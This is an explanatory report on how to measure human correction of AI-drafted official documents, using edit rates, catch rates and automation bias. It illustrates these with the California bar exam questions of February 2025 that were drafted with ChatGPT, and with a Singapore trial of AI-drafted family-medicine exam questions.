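# How much human correction AI drafts need in official assessments, and who is accountable for the errors

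## What counts as correction and how it is measured

Public bodies have begun to use generative AI to draft documents that their staff used to write, and staff correct the drafts before anyone relies on them. The UK Home Office tried a form of this in 2024. It used a large language model, an AI program trained on large amounts of text to generate more, to summarise asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists checked every summary before the pilot used it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information. Officials handled the affected cases in the usual way.

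How much correction AI drafts need, and who answers for the errors that get through, depends first on what counts as a correction. An official assessment is a judgement or record that comes out of a public process and affects a person's rights, qualification or treatment, or a public policy. Examples include asylum decisions, exam marks, care notes, police reports and analyses of public consultations. An AI draft is the text, mark or classification a model produces, before a person changes it. Post-editing, a term from the translation trade, means the changes a person makes to that draft before it goes into use. Sign-off is a named person's or body's approval of the corrected version for official use. The edit record consists of the stored AI draft, the later versions, and the log of who changed what and when.

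By these definitions, the specialists in the asylum pilot did no post-editing, because they rejected the summaries they found faulty and approved the rest. A reviewer who corrects a draft keeps it and changes what is wrong, whereas after a rejection somebody does the work without the draft. A reviewer who approves a draft changes nothing, so the file doesn't show whether they compared every line with the source or none.

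*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its account of people writing with AI. The writer accepts or rejects each passage the program proposes, and any editing after acceptance is counted separately. Writers often accept a passage and then spend considerable effort repairing it, so the number of acceptances is a poor measure of how good the passages were. Sign-off is a poor measure too, because it can follow any amount of checking, including none. A signature is better evidence of who approved a document than of whether that person found its errors.

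### The edit rate

The standard measure of how much people change comes from machine translation. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, wanted to count the edits that a person would have to make to turn a program's output into a good translation. They allowed four operations: inserting a word, deleting a word, substituting one word for another, and moving a run of adjacent words to another place, which they called a shift. Every operation costs one, and a shift costs one however many words it carries and however far. Punctuation marks count as words. For a corrected AI draft the formula is:

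Edit rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the corrected version

Their own example shows how edits are counted. The reference translation is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", which is 13 words. The program wrote "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Moving "this week" is one shift, changing "the Saudis" to "Saudi Arabia" takes two substitutions, and adding "American" is one insertion. Four edits divided by 13 words is 31%, even though the two sentences mean almost the same thing.

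A score against a ready-made reference therefore penalises harmless differences of wording. Snover and colleagues added a human-targeted version (HTER), in which an editor corrects the program's output and software measures the distance between the output and the corrected text. On 100 Arabic sentences that two systems had translated into English, the average score fell from 49.6% against four ready-made references to 33.5% against the editors' corrections. Researchers now apply HTER to AI drafts.

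The 2006 version of the calculation divided by the average length of the ready-made references, because annotators could otherwise have lowered their scores by writing long corrections. It is simpler to divide by the length of whichever reference text is in use, as *Towards English* (2026) does for legal translation from English into Mizo, a language of north-east India. When the corrected draft is the reference, this gives the formula above.

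The software looks for the smallest number of edits that would turn one version into the other. If an editor spends an hour writing and deleting but ends up with the original text, the score is zero. The rate can also exceed 100%. An editor who cuts a 100-word draft down to 40 of its words makes 60 deletions, and 60 deletions divided by the 40 remaining words is 150%.

Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, applied the measure to text from a language model. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write 324 replies to hateful and false claims, and asked 23 experts, some of them fact-checkers and some staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), to revise them. The fact-checkers changed 45.4% of the 108 drafts written in their own professional style. Their edit rate averaged 21.5% over all 108 drafts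 and 47.4% over those they changed. Martone and colleagues treat any rate above 40% as comparable in effort to a complete rewrite, a threshold they take from earlier translation research. The NGO staff changed 73.1% of their drafts, but more lightly, with an average edit rate of 36.0% per changed draft. Over all their drafts the rate averaged 26.4%, close to the fact-checkers' 21.5%, so the overall averages alone don't show that the fact-checkers mostly left drafts alone or nearly rewrote them, while the NGO staff made moderate changes to most of theirs.

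### Review time, unchanged drafts and the catch rate

Review time is the time a person spends reading, checking and changing a draft. It includes time spent on drafts that are left unchanged. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) tested whether review time follows the edit rate, using 200 answers to French accounting questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model wrote the answers, and four accounting experts each corrected all of them with the correct information available. Review time was measured from when an expert received an answer to when they submitted it.

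The correlation between translation edit rate and editing time was 0.42, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.28 when the calculation treated the reference information as text the editors already had. On that second test, a measure that detects copied and moved blocks of text reached 0.81. The likely reason is that pasting a paragraph takes a moment, but translation edit rate counts it as dozens of inserted words. The opposite is probably more common in official work, where an official may search a long transcript for ten minutes to check one date and then change one word or nothing.

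Some researchers therefore record time directly. *Time Is Effort* (2025) measures it for grammar-correction tools, and *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026) reports both seconds per turn and the edit rate for dialogues that respond to hate speech. The experts in the study by Martone and colleagues spent 44 hours in total, or about eight minutes per reply, including the replies they left unchanged.

The share of drafts accepted unchanged is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because it includes drafts that needed no correction and may include drafts that nobody checked, in unknown proportions. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers notes that software drafted from recorded consultations. Of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. Rejected drafts have no corrected version and so no edit rate, which means that an average edit rate leaves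 out the drafts that reviewers thought too flawed to correct.

For most official purposes, the more useful figure is the catch rate, the share of errors in the drafts that reviewers find and correct. It is also the hardest to obtain, because a log of corrections shows only the errors that were caught. The total has to come from an independent second reading of the same drafts or from planting known errors beforehand, as some experiments with clinical notes have done. The 9% of asylum summaries that the specialists removed is not a catch rate, because calculating one would also require a count of the faulty summaries they let through.

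Comparisons of error levels before and after review come closer to measuring correction. *For the record*, a review of voice-based documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made with speech recognition. This is a net figure, because the 7.8% includes any errors the checkers added. The review also says that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

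Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. It includes accepting an error because a machine produced it and disregarding correct information because the machine's output contradicts it.

Fluent text seems to make this worse. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several language models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-presented wrong answers as credible. Their ratings had no consequences for a third party, so the size of the effect in a government office is unknown.

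The 2006 translation experiment contains an earlier hint that editors favour the program's output. Snover and colleagues gave the corrected sentences to a second group of editors who had not seen that output, and this group changed another 0.63 words per sentence, mostly to fix small slips such as wrong tenses. The first editors had corrected too little, but they had also been coached to keep their edits to a minimum, so the result reflects both bias and coaching.

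### Why the edit rate does not measure need

An editor might make 20 changes of style to a 100-word summary, such as replacing "however" with "but". The edit rate is 20%, but none of the changes would affect a decision based on the summary. Another summary of the same length might say that the applicant did report a threat to the police, when in the interview transcript he explains why he did not. Adding the missing "not" gives an edit rate of 1%, though it could change the outcome of the claim. An office that used the edit rate to decide which drafts needed human attention would have people check the first summary but not the second.

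Much of what editors change is style. *Confident but Wrong* (2026), a study of automatic post-editing, sorts human corrections to Google Translate output by type. It classes 49.5% of the edits to literary texts as subjective. In news texts, 68.0% of the edits were repairs to fluency, most of them punctuation. Both sets are translations, and a caseworker correcting a summary may care less about punctuation, but the formula would not show whether her edits were of that kind.

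The rate also depends on who is editing. Among the physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of the software's words that each one changed ran from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% and family doctors 8.3%. (That study counts the share of the draft's own words that changed, a different denominator from the formula above, so its percentages do not compare directly with an HTER score.)

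Editors' instructions also affect the score. Snover and colleagues found that editors without an incentive to keep changes small produced much higher scores. Even among the editors they coached, average scores ranged from 29.9% to 36.4%.

A low edit rate can mean that the editors missed errors. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups edit machine translations of research abstracts from English into French, with the same written instructions. One group consisted of 16 specialists in language technology, the subject of the abstracts, and the other of four translators and linguists. The specialists' average edit rate was more than ten points higher. Minder and colleagues offer two explanations for the translators' lower rate, which the rate alone cannot distinguish: they had learned to make only necessary changes, or they lacked the subject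 knowledge to see what was wrong. A manual annotation of the 24 abstracts that both groups had edited supports the second explanation, at least in part, because the translators left almost twice as many errors uncorrected (131 against 68). However, nearly a third of the specialists' changes that the annotators classified (132 of 417) were to text that had been correct.

The usual remedy is to weight errors by severity. Minder and colleagues use a scale from translation assessment on which a neutral error scores 0 (the wording could be better but is not wrong), a minor error 1, a major error that affects comprehension 5, and a critical error that makes the content completely false or unusable 25. On this scale, the 20 style changes in the first summary total 0, or 20 if each fixed a minor error, and the missing "not" scores 25.

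The same weights can be applied to the catch rate. If a draft contains nine minor errors and one critical error, a reviewer who fixes only the nine minor ones has caught 90% of the errors by number but 26% by weight (9 of 34 points).

The 25-to-1 weighting is a convention, and a public body would have to set its own scale based on how an error affects the person concerned. Weighted totals can also depend on very few cases. For example, all the critical errors that the annotators found in the post-edited abstracts came from one text by one translator.

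Automatic weighting is harder still, because software has to recognise which small changes are serious. Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, used corrected translations of manuals and interface text to train a program that estimates translation quality. A score based on overlap with the corrected text is too high when a major error can be fixed by changing only a few characters, so they wrote rules to look for such cases and lower the score. Fang and colleagues instead give factual corrections and rewrites of meaning more weight than surface changes. Their weighted distance follows editing time somewhat better than a plain count of changed characters (a correlation of 0.69 against 0.59). But it estimates the editor's effort, which can be small even when the error is serious, since an editor who has spotted a missing "not" can restore it in a second.

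Another approach counts items of content instead of words. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compares a model's reply to a patient with a clinician's own reply and counts the items the clinician would have to add and delete. An omission then counts as a missing item, which is an improvement, but the score still weights every item equally.

### The errors that remain

What reaches the public is the remaining error: any error still present in the version that goes into use, whatever its origin. Part of it comes from the model and slipped past the reviewers. The rest is editor-introduced error, which was absent from the AI draft and which a person added during correction. Researchers who study edits in medicine allow for this as a matter of course. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which uses a language model to classify clinicians' edits to AI-written hospital discharge summaries,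 instructs that model to bear in mind that an edit may introduce a new error or add information the patient's notes do not support. The sum is short:

Remaining errors = model errors × (1 − catch rate) + editor-introduced errors

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, 90 of them faulty. Reviewers catch and repair 70% of the faulty ones but introduce errors into 10 that were sound. They therefore repair 63 and miss 27. Adding the 10 they spoiled leaves 37 faulty summaries in use, which lowers the share of faulty summaries from 9% to 3.7%.

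The annotated abstracts provide real counts for the formula. The figures in the first, second, fourth and fifth rows below come from the annotation by Minder and colleagues, with some added together. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

| | Subject specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine translation | 353 | 358 |
| Errors the editors corrected | 255 | 194 |
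| Catch rate | 72% | 54% |
| Errors the editors added | 33 | 26 |
| Remaining errors | 131 | 190 |
| Editors' share of remaining errors | 25% | 14% |

The group of editors that caught more errors and got better results also added slightly more errors of its own, although this difference was not statistically significant. People who change more text have more chances to damage it. The 72% can't be used to predict results in official work, because the numbers come from two dozen short texts and the specialists were encouraged to work on translations of their own papers, which few reviewers in a public office can do.

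The count of missed errors also includes cases where the editor changed a faulty passage but the new wording was faulty too. There were 30 of these among the specialists and 33 among the translators. The formula counts them as model errors that nobody caught, but both the model and the editor contributed to them, which makes it harder to say who is responsible.

Review reduces the number of faulty documents only if editors fix more than they spoil. They fix far more than they spoil when 90 in 1,000 summaries are faulty. If a better model produced only 10 faulty summaries in 1,000 and the other assumptions stayed the same, reviewers would miss 3 and spoil 10, leaving 13 faulty summaries instead of the 10 there would have been without review. In practice, editors would probably change less in better drafts and so spoil fewer of them. A body that weights faults by severity might also still prefer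 10 clumsy sentences to one reversed fact, but it would need the edit record to make that comparison, because the final versions alone do not show which faults came from the model and which from the editors.

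## The California bar exam of February 2025

In February 2025, about 4,200 people sat the California bar exam. Half of the score came from 200 multiple-choice questions, 29 of which a contractor had drafted with ChatGPT. The State Bar of California, the public corporation that licenses the state's lawyers and runs the exam, did not disclose this until April. By then the exam was already notorious because the testing platform had frozen and crashed on many candidates. The state ordered an audit, and the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) is the fullest account of what happened.

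Several groups of people read the drafts before the exam, and some made changes, unlike the specialists in the asylum pilot. The candidates' answers then allowed a separate check of the finished questions, because statistics can show which questions failed to distinguish strong candidates from weak ones.

### Why a contractor turned to ChatGPT

California used to take its multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit that writes and licenses them. The NCBE does not allow remote exams with its material. The State Bar wanted to offer a remote option, mainly to save money, since it expected the fund that pays for admissions to run out by 2026. It therefore needed its own questions and chose Kaplan, an exam preparation company, to write them.

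The schedule slipped almost at once. In May 2024 the NCBE wrote to Kaplan about copyright, and the State Bar and Kaplan did not sign a contract until August 9. That left six months to write, review and finalise the questions, a process that may take the NCBE up to three years. The State Bar could have bought the national questions as a fallback until November 1, but it first pretested its own questions a week later.

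The contract required questions in seven legal subjects but did not list the topics within each. It also let Kaplan use questions that the State Bar had written for an exam for first-year law students. That exam covers contracts, criminal law and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), but not every topic that the bar exam requires in those subjects. Kaplan had been told it could use the first-year questions in those subjects, so it did not write replacements. State Bar staff noticed the missing topics in October. They assumed that Kaplan had no time to write questions on them and turned to ACS Ventures, the psychometric contractor responsible for checking that the exam measured what it should.

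ACS Ventures had already written questions with AI once. In August it had advised the State Bar to try out 49 questions in a November trial exam, but Kaplan's contract provided for only 35. The State Bar took the advice without amending the contract, which left it 14 questions short, and in late September it asked ACS Ventures to supply them. Eleven of the 14 did well enough in the trial to be used on the bar exam. The other 18 AI drafts on the bar exam came from a second request, which a program director in the admissions office emailed to the company on October 30.

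The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, a petition of April 2025, describes a simple drafting process. Staff listed the topics and the number of questions they needed. ACS Ventures wrote prompts, ran them through ChatGPT, and edited the results to give the questions a standard structure. (The audit calls ChatGPT open-source, which it is not.) The company did not check whether the law was right, the wording was biased, or the question suited a new lawyer. Those checks were left to the State Bar's reviewers.

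### How the State Bar reviewed the questions

The first reviewers were panels drawn from 17 people: nine from law schools, six recently licensed attorneys and two other legal experts. ACS Ventures trained the panelists and ran the sessions. The panelists judged whether each question was in the right topic area, tested the minimum competence of a new lawyer and was free of bias. They also judged whether the official answer was correct and the other options plausible but wrong. Nobody told them which questions came from Kaplan, the first-year exam or ChatGPT. This was a sound precaution, since knowing the source might have made panelists harsher on the AI drafts or, through automation bias, more lenient.

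The selection of panelists was weaker. Professional testing standards call for an organisation to document how it picks its experts and what qualifies them, but the State Bar had no written criteria. Staff began with people they had worked with or knew through law schools, and later searched lists of attorneys licensed in the previous five years. One panelist's licence was inactive. The California State Auditor says the State Bar had no assurance that the panelists were qualified as a group, though it does not claim that they were incompetent.

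The panels could recommend changes but did not make them. Kaplan revised its own questions in response to the feedback and sent them back. No one sent the AI drafts and the first-year questions back for revision, so the next reviewer, a single subject matter expert, edited them. He was instructed to make sure that the official answer and the topic were correct, edit each question to the State Bar's guidelines, and add comments. He could also disagree with the panels. He received the questions in eight batches over the development period.

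The NCBE employs 14 independent experts, two for each of the seven subjects, and each works in their own field. California had one generalist for all seven subjects, and the State Bar's program analyst could not explain why.

After the expert's review, the admissions office checked the questions' grammar and style and approved them. This check was evidently light, since Leah Wilson, the executive director at the time, acknowledged that the agency had not copy-edited the questions and that she learned of typos from Reddit, according to Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025), which cites the Los Angeles Times.

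The State Bar finalised the questions on January 10. Twelve days before the exam, it asked the same expert to read all 200 again. He found 60 that needed small corrections of wording or grammar and six more that might be legally inaccurate. Staff had already printed the exam papers and uploaded the questions to the testing platform, so they changed nothing, and candidates sat an exam in which the reviewer had flagged about a third of the questions. None of those errors counts as caught, because nobody corrected them.

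#### Pretesting, and the 23 questions that skipped a step

Pretesting means giving a question to real candidates without scoring it, to see how it performs. The NCBE pretests every question, usually by mixing 25 unscored questions into a 200-question exam. The State Bar pretested 49 questions in its November trial and used the best 35 in February, so the other 165 questions on the February exam had not been pretested.

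The trial also left a gap in the review. The expert had no time to review most of the trial questions beforehand, and he had not seen 23 of the 35 that went on to the bar exam. The State Bar then chose not to edit these 23 because it planned to use them as benchmarks for measuring the rest, and rewording a question invalidates its performance record. The statistical argument is reasonable, but it meant treating good performance in the trial as a substitute for legal review. When the expert finally saw the 23 in his late read-through, he marked two as possibly wrong in law.

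The 23 questions that skipped expert review are a different set from the 23 AI drafts that counted towards candidates' scores, though the two may overlap slightly. ACS Ventures had drafted 11 of the 35 trial questions on the exam and Kaplan the other 24, so at least 12 of the 23 unreviewed questions were Kaplan's.

In its petition, the State Bar told the Supreme Court that at least one subject matter expert had reviewed every question for legal accuracy before the exam. This is literally true because of the read-through, but the statement omits that the read-through was the only expert review of 23 questions and came too late for anyone to act on it.

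### How the questions performed

After the exam, ACS Ventures analysed all 200 questions. It measured difficulty as the share of candidates who chose the official answer, with a target between 30% and 80%. It also measured discrimination, which compares how candidates did on one question with how they did on the whole exam, with a target above 0.10. A value below zero means that weaker candidates were more likely than stronger ones to pick the official answer, a sign that the question may be misleading or its answer wrong. The company also checked whether at least three of the four options had each attracted 5% of candidates, because an option that almost nobody chooses does not help to test candidates.

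In one AI-drafted question on criminal law, half of the candidates chose an option that was marked wrong, 34% chose the official answer, and the discrimination value was −0.15. The question was removed from scoring. Another question remained in scoring even though 56% chose a wrong option and only 18% chose the official answer. Its discrimination value was positive (0.14) because the candidates who chose the official answer tended to be stronger.

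ACS Ventures flagged 40 of the 200 questions for performance problems, and 13 of the 40 were AI drafts. AI drafts made up 14.5% of the exam and 32.5% of the flagged questions.

The State Bar scored 19 of the 40 flagged questions because it needed them to cover the required law and because, it argued, they did not harm the reliability of the exam. It had always planned to score 175 questions and leave out 25, as the NCBE does. ACS Ventures first removed all 17 questions with negative discrimination, then eight more to bring each subject down to 25 questions. The State Bar did not tell the company about the six questions that the expert had found legally doubtful until after these removals. Two were already out. The other four were then removed, and no well-performing questions were left to replace them, so 171 questions counted and 29 went unscored.

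The counts by source come from the California State Auditor and the State Bar's petition:

| | AI drafts (ACS Ventures) | Kaplan | First-year exam | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 | 200 |
| Flagged for performance | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) | 40 (20%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) | 29 (15%) |
| – for negative discrimination | 6 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
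| – to balance the subjects | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| – for possible legal error only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Scored | 23 | 100 | 48 | 171 |

Removing the 29 questions raised the reliability of the multiple-choice section from 0.87 to 0.89. The State Bar wanted at least 0.80. The AI-drafted questions that remained performed much like the other scored questions. Their average discrimination was 0.18, compared with 0.21 for Kaplan's questions and 0.19 for the first-year questions, and they were slightly easier.

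### Whether AI drafting was the cause

The removal rates of 21%, 15% and 11% are weak evidence. If the 29 removals had been spread at random across the 200 questions, they would have included six or more AI drafts about 22% of the time. If the State Bar had removed four AI drafts instead of six, the AI removal rate would have been 14%, slightly below Kaplan's.

The flags are harder to attribute to chance. If 40 flags were distributed at random, 13 or more would fall on the AI drafts less than once in a thousand tries. The gap in negative discrimination (6 of 29 AI drafts against 11 of the other 171 questions) would arise by chance about 2% of the time. So the AI drafts on this exam were probably worse as a group, but they differed from the other questions in several ways, so these results don't show that AI authorship was the cause.

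They covered different law, for one thing. Staff had ordered most of them to fill gaps, and 21 of the 29 were in criminal law and procedure or torts. Twelve of the 13 flags fell there too. In criminal law and procedure ACS Ventures flagged eight of its 14 AI drafts and only one of the 15 questions from other sources, which looks damning, but the AI drafts were there precisely because the first-year questions left topics out. Some of those topics may simply be harder to write about. In torts it flagged four of seven AI drafts and all three of Kaplan's. (The Daily Journal's *AI-generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems, State Bar says* (2025) reported eight flags among 10 AI questions on criminal law. Ten is the number that the State Bar scored.)

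Fewer lawyers had also worked on the AI-drafted questions. Kaplan's attorneys wrote, edited and reviewed their questions over several rounds before delivery, then revised them again after the panels. Before the AI drafts arrived, only specialists in test statistics had checked them, and only for structure. Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the law school of the University of California, Irvine, told the ABA Journal that it was irresponsible to use questions drafted by "nonlawyer psychometricians". Her complaint would apply even if they had not used ChatGPT. If the same people had written 18 questions by hand in November, under the same deadline, those questions might have done just as badly.

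Pretesting also seems to have helped. ACS Ventures flagged none of the six AI drafts in civil procedure, evidence and real property. In October, staff were trying to fill gaps in other subjects, so these six probably came from the November trial, which had already removed the weakest questions.

The evidence on legal accuracy is weak, but it favours the AI drafts. The expert thought six questions might be wrong in law. Four were Kaplan's, two came from the first-year exam, and none was drafted with ChatGPT. Six is a very small number, however, and the expert was one generalist reading under time pressure.

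To isolate the effect of AI drafting, a researcher would have to have people and a model write questions on the same topics, then edit both sets the same way. Some controlled trials have tried to do this, but the State Bar's figures come from running an exam and cannot substitute for a controlled trial.

### How much the reviewers caught

The California State Auditor also checked how each reviewer had judged the 29 unscored questions. The panels had found issues in 17 (59%) and passed 12. The subject matter expert had reviewed 25 of them in his first review and approved all 25 after making his own revisions. The admissions office approved all 29. In his last read-through, the expert thought six might be legally inaccurate and seven needed minor revision, and he passed the other 16.

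The panels' catch rate is unknown because nobody counted the faults in the original drafts. The 59% figure does not measure it, since it leaves out the reviewers' successes. If a panel spotted a bad question and the expert repaired it, the question probably performed well and was not among the 29. The panels had found something wrong with the 17, and the expert had then revised or at least approved most of them, yet they still ended up unscored. Either the revisions missed the real fault, or they introduced a new one, or the State Bar dropped the question for reasons unrelated to quality, as it did with some of the eight it removed for balance.

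The auditor argues that the panels should have identified nearly all the questions with issues such as excessive difficulty, since one of their tasks was to judge what a new lawyer ought to know. This seems to expect too much of expert review. A lawyer can tell that an answer is wrong, but it is much harder to predict whether 18% or 60% of candidates will choose it. The NCBE has 14 experts and far more time, and it still pretests every question. Expert review and pretesting find different faults. California did some of each, but some questions received only one of the two.

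A question's statistics can also be misleading. One of Kaplan's questions had negative discrimination, but editing would not have prevented this, because the platform had apparently failed to deliver the question properly and only a few candidates were able to answer it.

The record is better than most but still insufficient to establish who caused the errors. The State Bar kept a master spreadsheet that tracked each question's source and the reviewers' decision on it, and the audit's findings on the review chain rest largely on that spreadsheet. The auditor rated the data as of "undetermined reliability", which may affect the precision of the counts, but held that the evidence as a whole supported the findings. Neither the audit nor the petition compares ChatGPT's original text with the version candidates saw or reports how many words were changed, so no edit rate is available. When an AI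 draft failed, the fault could have been in ChatGPT's output, ACS Ventures' restructuring, or the expert's revisions, and the published figures don't show which.

### Who answered for it

By the time of the audit, the managers who had overseen question development had left the State Bar, and no remaining employee could tell the auditors who had decided to ask ACS Ventures for questions. The evidence consists of a few messages and conversations. In May 2024, the director of admissions and the office's special counsel talked with ACS Ventures about using AI to produce first drafts. On October 30, a program director sent the request for questions and copied the director of admissions.

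None of them told the executive director, the Board of Trustees that governs the State Bar, or the Committee of Bar Examiners, which is responsible for the exam's content. No rule required them to, and the State Bar had no written policy on which exam changes staff must take to their superiors. In a statement quoted by the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, a spokesperson said admissions staff had made the decision without clearly communicating it to leadership, and called this "a breakdown".

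The Supreme Court had not known about the use of AI either. In April 2025 it asked the State Bar to explain how and why it had used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025), and the State Bar responded in its petition. On May 2 the justices approved the scoring, but they remained concerned about how the questions had been drafted and ordered the State Bar to use the national multiple-choice test in July, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025).

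The court also approved a lower passing score, which, together with later adjustments, raised the pass rate from an estimated 36% to 65.3%. These measures were a remedy for the crashes and other failures in running the exam, not for the AI drafts. The State Bar sued Meazure Learning, the company that ran the testing platform, but the audit mentions no claim against ACS Ventures.

#### One contractor, several roles

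ACS Ventures was involved in almost every stage. It recommended the larger trial that created the shortage of 14 questions, and it wrote the questions that filled it. It designed the review process and ran the panels that judged its own drafts. After the exam, it measured how all the questions performed and recommended which to score.

The California State Auditor describes this as a risk of perceived conflict of interest and does not accuse ACS Ventures of favouring its own work. There is no strong reason in the numbers to do so. The company removed every question with negative discrimination, regardless of source. It kept seven of its own 13 flagged questions in the scoring (54%) and 12 of the 27 from other sources (44%), a small difference given such small counts. ACS Ventures also produced the figures that show the AI drafts doing worst. Even so, choosing which flagged questions to keep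 involved judgement about coverage, and the State Bar had nobody independent to check it. The State Bar accepted that the concentration of roles had increased the risk.

#### The AI clauses that applied only to Kaplan

The State Bar had already addressed AI in its contract with Kaplan. People had to conceive and write each question, and Kaplan could use AI only to improve something that a person had already created. Kaplan had to disclose the extent and nature of any AI use before delivery and follow the US Copyright Office's guidance on who can own such work.

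ACS Ventures' contract had no such terms. The December 2023 contract covered psychometric services, and staff ordered exam questions under a clause that let the State Bar request additional research and advice. In November 2024, after making both requests, staff amended the contract, but only to raise the company's pay. The amendment mentioned neither question writing nor AI. Kaplan's clauses would have barred ACS Ventures' method, in which ChatGPT drafted the questions and people edited them. The State Bar held its professional question writer to a stricter standard than its statistician. There is no sign that anyone chose this. The two contracts were written for different jobs, and nobody revised ACS Ventures' terms to cover question writing when the company took it on.

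The wider legal question is how far a contractor should be responsible for errors in AI drafts that a public body has approved. In this case, the State Bar could not hold ACS Ventures to a quality standard for the questions because it had not set one.

#### The auditor's view and the State Bar's reply

The auditor wrote that the use of AI was "not inherently problematic". The Supreme Court had recommended in October 2024 that the State Bar look at new technologies, including AI, to make testing cheaper and more reliable. The auditor criticized the State Bar for introducing AI without a structured process or the knowledge of the people responsible for the exam. However, a heading elsewhere in the report states that allowing ACS Ventures to use AI increased the risk of performance problems. The two positions are compatible if the risk came from using AI drafts without adequate review, and most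 of the recommendations address review and oversight.

The auditor recommended that by December 2026 the State Bar adopt one review process for all multiple-choice questions, whatever their source, with enough time scheduled to make and check corrections before the exam. It also recommended requiring managers' approval for any request to a contractor that falls outside its contract. The auditor wanted different contractors to handle different stages, with formal oversight of any contractor that has several roles. It recommended that by January 2027 the State Bar also define which changes to the exam count as substantive and require staff to take them to the leadership.

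The State Bar agreed with all the recommendations. It disputed some of the findings but declined to say which, citing its lawsuit against Meazure Learning. It had already made several changes. In June 2025 the Committee of Bar Examiners approved a plan for 21 subject matter experts, three per subject, and adopted written criteria for panelists. Since November 2025 an internal framework has required the Board's approval before anyone uses AI to draft bar exam questions.

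These rules may get little use because the State Bar has asked the Supreme Court to adopt the NCBE's new national exam from July 2028. If the court agrees and does not ask for a California component, the State Bar will stop writing multiple-choice questions for the bar exam.

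## Trials of exam questions drafted by AI and edited by people

In 2026, researchers in Singapore gave the same candidates two sets of questions on the same topics, one written by educators and one drafted by ChatGPT and edited by doctors. This came close to a controlled comparison, which the California exam could not provide. The ChatGPT questions seemed just as clear to the candidates and were no easier, but they were probably worse at telling strong candidates from weak ones.

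### How to judge a question

As in California, difficulty is the share of candidates who answer correctly, so a higher figure means an easier question. The acceptable range is set by convention. The Singapore researchers wanted 25% to 75%, compared with California's 30% to 80%, so a question that 78% of candidates get right would be acceptable in California but too easy in Singapore.

The usual measure of discrimination is a correlation between getting the question right and scoring well on the rest of the test:

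Discrimination = (average score of those who got it right − average score of those who got it wrong) ÷ standard deviation of all scores × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of candidates who got the question right, and the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. Suppose 60 out of 100 candidates get a question right. On the rest of the test, those 60 average 21 points and the other 40 average 19, with a standard deviation of 4. Dividing the 2-point gap by 4 gives 0.5, and multiplying that by √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, gives a discrimination of 0.24. If the averages were reversed, the value would be −0.24, meaning that weaker candidates did better on the question. With the same p and standard deviation, a value of 0.18 means a gap of about 1.5 points between the two groups, and 0.09 means a gap of about 0.7.

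Small samples make these discrimination values unreliable. If a question's true discrimination is 0.10, a trial with 73 candidates will produce a negative value by chance about one time in five. With 203 candidates this happens about one time in 13, and with the roughly 4,200 candidates who sat the California exam it would practically never happen. Small trials are therefore better for comparing groups of questions than for rejecting individual ones.

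Wrong options count as unused if fewer than 5% of candidates choose them, the same threshold as in California. A five-option question with three unused options is effectively a choice between two. Very easy questions have unused options however well they are written, because if 90% of candidates answer correctly, at most two wrong options can reach 5% each. Sometimes a wrong option attracts the stronger candidates, which suggests that it may be defensible as an answer.

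### The Singapore trial

In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested 60 questions on 73 doctors preparing for Singapore's national knowledge test in family medicine. For each of 30 topics, ChatGPT-5.1 drafted one question and a clinician-educator wrote another. Both used the same sample question and writing guidance. The doctors answered all 60 questions in random order without knowing which ones ChatGPT had drafted.

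Every AI draft went through one structured round of review and editing, followed by a final check. The editors looked at clinical accuracy, agreement with local guidelines, phrasing, and whether each question had a single best answer. They also checked whether each wrong option reflected a mistake a doctor might really make. They knew they were editing AI drafts. The same team reviewed the educators' questions for topic, answer and format.

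The trial assessed only the finished questions, using statistics and ratings, and did not measure the edit rate or review time. It also had no third set of unedited AI drafts, so it can't show how much the editors improved the questions or whether they introduced some of the faults.

| | Edited AI questions | Educators' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 30 | 19.1 | 21.1 |
| Questions of suitable difficulty | 18 | 13 |
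| Questions that were too easy | 10 | 15 |
| Mean discrimination | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Questions with negative discrimination | 6 | 3 |
| Questions with three or four unused wrong options | 17 | 13 |
| Questions with wrong options that drew stronger doctors | 14 | 9 |
| Reliability | 0.38 | 0.60 |

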